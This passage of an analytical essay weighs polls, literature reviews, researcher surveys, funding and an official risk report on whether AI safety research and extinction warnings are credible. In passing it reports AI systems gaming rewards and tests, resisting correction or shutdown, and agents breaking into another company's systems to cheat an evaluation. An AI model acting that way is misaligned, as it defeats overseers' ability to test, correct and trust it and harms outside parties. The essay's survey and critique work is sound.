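The existing examples suggest that AI companies can attract money without warning about the technology's dangers. LeCun raised money without such warnings, and Nvidia prospered while Jensen Huang complained about doom-laden narratives. The models' abilities gave investors ample reason to put money into AI. Neither Marcus nor Serazio measured whether fear gave them any more.

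### The polls and the calendar

Pollsters had found Americans turning against parts of the industry well before Coxon resigned. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov each found at least 71% of respondents opposed to a data centre in their own area. Several trackers show the change occurring in February and March 2026. Serazio also called AI "deeply unpopular", based on a Pew Research Center survey published in June.

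These polls were taken before Coxon's thread and include no later results for comparison. The figures on data centres are about power bills and local building, and don't measure fear of extinction or trust in AI companies and their researchers. The thread could easily have moved these attitudes in different directions. A reader who believed Coxon might trust the companies less and the researchers who spoke up more. Another might conclude from Hubinger's reply that the researchers were reckless to keep working.

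To detect such changes, a pollster would have to ask comparable samples the same questions in, say, August and late September. Even then, it would be hard to attribute any change to Coxon. The reports on the Hugging Face attack came out on 26 August. On 9 September Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board with his own warning about losing control, and Amodei's essay followed three days later. A survey in late September would have measured the combined effect of all these events.

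Lichtenberg lists Bernie Sanders's plan to pause AI development as part of the political response to Coxon, but Sanders had announced it on 3 September, five days before the thread. Senator Ted Cruz's reaction came after the thread. He called it "scary as hell".

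## What papers, funding and expert surveys show about the field's standing

Reviews of published papers give some idea of whether AI safety research mixes engineering with speculation the way the public debate does. Surveys of AI researchers give some idea of how seriously the wider profession takes the danger. Television interviews are a poor guide to what AI safety researchers publish, and polls about data centres don't show what other scientists think of these researchers.

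### Two searches of the same databases

Two academic reviews of the published research reached nearly opposite conclusions. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) found a great deal of concrete work on the faults of current systems. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) found bold and often unsupported claims about machines escaping human control. Both used Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research, less than a year apart, and differed mainly in what they searched for.

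| | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Bareis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of search | 1 November 2023 | 27 September 2024 |
| Search terms | AI or machine learning, with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" | AI, with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction"; or phrases such as "rogue AI" |
| Papers found | 2,666, plus 117 traced through citations | 188, after removing 45 duplicates |
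| Papers kept | 383 | 81 |
| Main reasons for exclusion | Not mainly about AI, no stated need for safe AI, or too specific to one application | Existential risk not the main subject |

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also required a word about a stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". They followed citations from 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper with the cleaning robot.

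The reviewers sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to keep a classifier accurate when some of its training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction, and included a few papers on existential risk. Kasirzadeh, one of the reviewers, adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete remedy and only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction.

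The word "robust" probably accounts for much of this result. An engineer who helps an image classifier cope with blurry photographs may well say that the work makes AI safer, and so pass the reviewers' filter, without ever having thought of joining the field. The review also misses much of what critics have in mind. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge leaving out most preprints and company research, and forums such as LessWrong, where people in the field do much of their arguing. Anthropic's blackmail study, *AI 2027* and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack all came out as online reports, so a similar search today could easily miss them.

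Bareis and colleagues' search has the opposite bias. It would exclude a paper on reward hacking that never mentions extinction, but might include a philosopher's essay on conscious machines. Their review can therefore show how good the literature on existential risk is, but not how much of AI safety research is speculative. Readers also can't combine the two samples and conclude that 81 of 464 papers, or about 17%, concern extinction, because the reviewers applied different filters and some papers may be in both samples.

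A third review, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), began with 1,781 documents and kept 86 about large-scale threats to whole societies or economies. Its 13 categories of risk range from environmental harm and structural discrimination to loss of control. Because the review defines systemic risk by scale, it includes both present harms and speculative ones.

### How weak is the literature on extinction?

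Bareis and colleagues read each paper at least twice. They criticize many of the papers for defining AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable share for bringing in consciousness or sentience without explaining how a machine would acquire either. One paper divides the future at the moment when AI entities "acquire self-consciousness". Others attach numbers to events nobody knows how to predict. One gives a 5% chance that AI will match people within the next few years, and another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures have an "aura of perceived objectivity" that turns their authors into experts. They also say that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money and politics that any future AI would depend on.

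The last complaint is a good one, because a forecast that ignores the supply of chips leaves out something that could easily delay the events it predicts. *AI 2027* models computing power in detail, so it does better here than the journal articles apparently do. The complaint about sentience matters less. It may be a fair criticism of the papers that rely on sentience, but Bostrom's argument about badly chosen goals doesn't need a conscious machine.

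Bareis and colleagues write that a fault occurs in "many papers" or is "very widespread", and illustrate it with quotations, but they don't say how many of the 81 papers contain it, which is a weakness of their review. Summerfield and colleagues made a similar complaint about the use of anecdotes in research on scheming. The 81 papers also include work by critics of the extinction thesis. In one, David Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims about runaway intelligence need extraordinary evidence.

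Bareis and colleagues are also less careful about politics than they ask others to be about technology. They write that Vice President Vance's ties to technology investors helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but Vance had dismissed worries about AI safety at the Paris summit.

Some researchers who take existential risk seriously concede part of the criticism. Existential Risk Observatory's *Solving the Right Problem*, a joint project with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is reviewing the ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. According to the project's website, the field "lacks a consolidated overview" of them, and researchers and policymakers may be working from different or unexamined assumptions. The 2023 extinction statement had the same problem, since it did not specify how AI might cause extinction.

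Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that treating AI safety as a field about existential risk may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance among those who reject the predictions. Kasirzadeh adds that practical lawmakers may hear "mere science fiction". These effects are plausible, and California's debate over SB 1047 offers some support for the point about lawmakers, but a count of papers can't test them. The review shows that many people do technical safety work without discussing extinction, but it doesn't show that the subject has driven any of them away. Someone could find out by asking the researchers who wrote the 383 papers whether they describe their work as AI safety and, if not, why.

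### Mueller's case against the whole idea

Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied information technology policy for four decades, criticized the idea of artificial general intelligence in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025. According to the abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, the idea is "an unscientific myth" that rests on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have goals and a wish to preserve themselves, and that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. Mueller bases his argument on computer science, economics and philosophy rather than on a sample of papers.

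He says the boat that circled a lagoon for points shows a fault in the reward, not a machine with a will of its own, and OpenAI explained it the same way. He then says computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong. That was true of the boat, but developers still can't reliably stop language models from cheating.

The third fallacy is the most useful part of his argument. A data centre can't maintain itself or build anything without people, and many stories about AI takeover pass over this quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares did address it, by having Sable acquire human helpers. But an AI doesn't need unlimited power or generality to be dangerous. In one of the papers Bareis and colleagues reviewed, the AI only has to be better than people in some strategically important fields, such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

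In a post for the Internet Governance Project, which he directs, Mueller argues that safety researchers have a strong incentive to find danger, much as a doctoral student in the social sciences needs a statistically significant result. A finding that an advanced model is just software that people build and manage, he argues, would not make the front page. He says the evidence of autonomy in experiments disappears once the experimenters disclose their instructions and training, as a spirit fails to appear at a séance when somebody turns on the lights.

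This describes some cases well. Geoffrey Hinton's story of a chatbot that didn't want to be shut down looked much less remarkable once readers knew what the testers had told it to do. But the more OpenAI and METR disclosed about the Hugging Face attack, the clearer it became that the agents were doing something nobody had asked for.

Mueller grants that not all safety research is wrong. He would rename it "software liability research" and have it study how particular applications cause harm and who should pay for that harm. An AI company whose agents damage another company's systems would be an obvious subject, regardless of anyone's views on extinction.

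### What AI researchers expect

Müller and Bostrom (2016) write in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people worried about superintelligence while others ignored it or considered it science fiction. They therefore sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts expected superintelligence within 30 years of machines reaching a high level of general ability.

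The best-known surveys since then come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI. It surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, and received responses from 352 of them in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the latest answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The project calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 survey, listed on the same web page, was larger.

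The 2023 survey included several questions about the danger. One was how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 people answered it, giving a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%, close to the real results, but hardly any of them would accept 16% as their own estimate. According to an AI Impacts post reproduced by DailyAI, about a third to a half of respondents gave more than 10%, depending on the wording. The question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of any answer was about extinction.

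Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to this framing and to the project's funding from effective altruists, whose movement has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Asking for a probability of extinction may lead respondents to see it as a realistic possibility. But a question that never mentioned extinction could miss people who think about it only when asked. Wording always affects survey results somewhat, so it helps to compare surveys by people with different views.

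### What AI researchers worry about

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people in June and July 2024 who had recently posted AI papers to an online archive. The team includes Jack Stilgoe, whom Philip Ball quoted as saying that existential claims may serve as a smokescreen. Their questions included "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted 3,718 answers into categories.

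| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy. It shows that the researchers who warn about extinction on television are unusual in what worries them most. But it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, because fraud is already happening.

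O'Donovan and colleagues also infer that researchers see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, but that doesn't follow from a question that allowed only one worry. They also counted alignment and control separately, which makes the existential worry look a little smaller than it might be. Together the two come to at most 7%, about the same as worry about jobs.

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take the survey. Of these, 7,595 started it and 5,318 finished, and the researchers analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started, whereas the analysed responses came from 4.3% of those invited. If people with strong opinions were more likely to reply, the results could be biased in either direction.

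Answers to other questions in the survey suggest that AI researchers are optimistic but still see many dangers. Of the researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% in an earlier survey of the British public. Asked to pick harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others, who classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% of the public fell into that group. Ambivalent scientists are easily overlooked in a debate between people who expect extinction and people who find the idea absurd.

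In one survey, 76% of 475 members of a leading AI association thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general AI. This is a forecast, and when Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI researchers' forecasts, he found that they tended to underestimate the pace of progress.

### Do other researchers find the field credible?

None of these surveys appears to have asked AI researchers directly whether they trust AI safety research or whether talk of extinction has changed their opinion of it. Two results come fairly close.

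In the 2023 survey, according to DailyAI, about 70% of respondents thought AI safety research should have a higher priority. That result would be unlikely if the field had lost the respect of other AI researchers. But the question covered all research meant to reduce the risks of AI, including work on both noisy labels and superintelligence, so a respondent could have wanted much more work on noisy labels and none on superintelligence.

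By contrast, some answers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey match the complaints that critics say AI safety provokes. About 5% of respondents worried most about exaggeration, which the survey classed as "hype", and fewer worried most about existential risk. One complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Another, whose answer was classed under malicious use, specified that they were not worried about anything like HAL or Skynet. However, the "hype" category also covers exaggerated promises, so many of the respondents in it may have been thinking of people selling AI rather than safety researchers.

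An experiment could settle more than another opinion poll. A researcher could send the same technical paper to several hundred AI scientists, add an opening paragraph about human extinction to half the copies, and ask everyone to rate the quality of the work. Lower ratings for those copies would be the first direct evidence that such talk hurts the field's credibility. The experiment would be most informative now, because all of these surveys predate the Hugging Face attack.

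### Where the experts disagree

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of AI risk, which range from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It argues that so much concern among knowledgeable people deserves serious attention "rather than dismissal as science fiction". That seems right, but the list isn't a sample of any defined group, and such a wide range shows that the experts have no shared method for estimating the risk.

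*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the source of such differences by analysing the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, which features many prominent people in AI. Several language models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. Two human coders checked the arguments of thirty speakers.

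The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Koçak and colleagues paired each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one from a different guest. The two contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for AI's effect on human relationships. The guests disagreed mostly about what will happen and what would cause it, and rarely about current facts or whether extinction would be bad.

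LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects each new danger to produce countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. But Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence permanently would take the most complex software ever written, running without bugs for a hundred years or more, and that people would get no second chance if it failed.

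The dispute is therefore over extrapolations, in the sense used for the drone story. Better records of what AI has already done would improve the public debate, but would not be enough to make these two agree. The podcast guests also stated about 95% of their forecasts outright but left roughly a third of their claims about causes unspoken, so a listener is more likely to hear that something will happen than why. The figure for causal claims is approximate because the language models had to reconstruct the unspoken premises. Neither Fridman's guests nor the people on LeCun and Yampolskiy's list are a random sample of experts.

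### Following the money

Critics who say existential risk distracts from present harms could make a strong case with budgets, because money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. In 2023 Lazar and Nelson raised this worry in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a letter to *Science*. They wrote that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from current systems. They also noted that Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models.

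A critic would expect the two changes at the companies if safety research were replacing work on present harms. The same changes would also occur if the companies were cutting costs everywhere except in AI. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing whether the companies that spent the most on AI safety also cut their other teams the most.

Britain's £100 million for the taskforce is hard to classify because the taskforce became what is now the AI Security Institute, which works on both catastrophic risks and present harms. Only part of the money can be counted as spending on existential risk.

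Any funding total depends on which work is counted. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that AI safety has become a funding area for grantmakers although nobody has agreed on which topics it covers. Suppose a foundation gives $40 million to make classifiers more reliable, $30 million to monitor AI agents, $20 million to stop people using AI to build biological weapons, and $10 million for theoretical work on superintelligence. On a strict definition of existential risk, only the theoretical work counts, which is 10% of the budget. If monitoring and biological weapons count as well, the figure is 60%, and neither definition is unreasonable.

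Publication counts have a similar problem. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of safety papers had grown since 2016, but they attribute this partly to the spread of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The increase doesn't show whether interest in extinction also grew. A useful estimate of priorities, whether in money or papers, would need published definitions and a list of borderline items, so that readers who disagreed could reclassify those items and recalculate.

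### An official attempt to grade the evidence

After the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, the governments that attended commissioned a regular scientific assessment of AI's risks. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, signed the extinction statement.

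Bengio and colleagues say that some of the risks are already causing documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. They also describe how strong the evidence is.

| Subject | Evidence reported in February 2026 | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images | Well documented, but with little systematic data on how common or severe they are | Observed events |
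| Cyberattacks | AI companies report that criminals and state-linked groups are using their tools | Observed events |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-written material can be as effective as human writing | Test results |
| Biological weapons | Companies' tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help | Inconclusive test results, extended to a real attack |
| Unreliable safety tests | Models more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes | Test results |
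| AI abilities in 2030 | Progress could stall, continue or speed up dramatically | Extrapolation |

This is close to what critics such as Marcus have asked for. A reader can see that fraud is happening now and that the concern about biological weapons rests on tests that failed to rule out a danger. But the chapters group risks by cause rather than by strength of evidence. Loss of control and everyday unreliability both appear as malfunctions, and someone who reads only the table of contents could think they are equally well established.

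Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments but make no policy recommendations. Governments that act early may get stuck with rules that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Wiener and Newsom faced the same choice over SB 1047.

The new edition is also narrower than the first. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise with the most capable systems and leaves those broader subjects to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. It still covers fraud, intimate images and jobs. A critic may see the new focus as a distraction from present harms, which now get less space, but dividing the work between two panels is reasonable if the other panel does its share.

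The list of contributors is some evidence of the field's standing. Kasirzadeh, who objects to equating AI safety with extinction, helped write the report. The senior advisers include Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the letter to *Science*, and Arvind Narayanan, known for arguing that AI is a normal technology. The report doesn't necessarily represent their views, and they may have joined partly to correct it. Still, they evidently thought an assessment of AI safety was worth their time, even with a chair who has warned of extinction.

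New evidence appears too quickly for a yearly report to stay current. In February, the report by Bengio and colleagues described models that exploit loopholes in evaluations as a difficulty for safety testers. By July, OpenAI's agents had tried to cheat on an evaluation by breaking into another company's systems.
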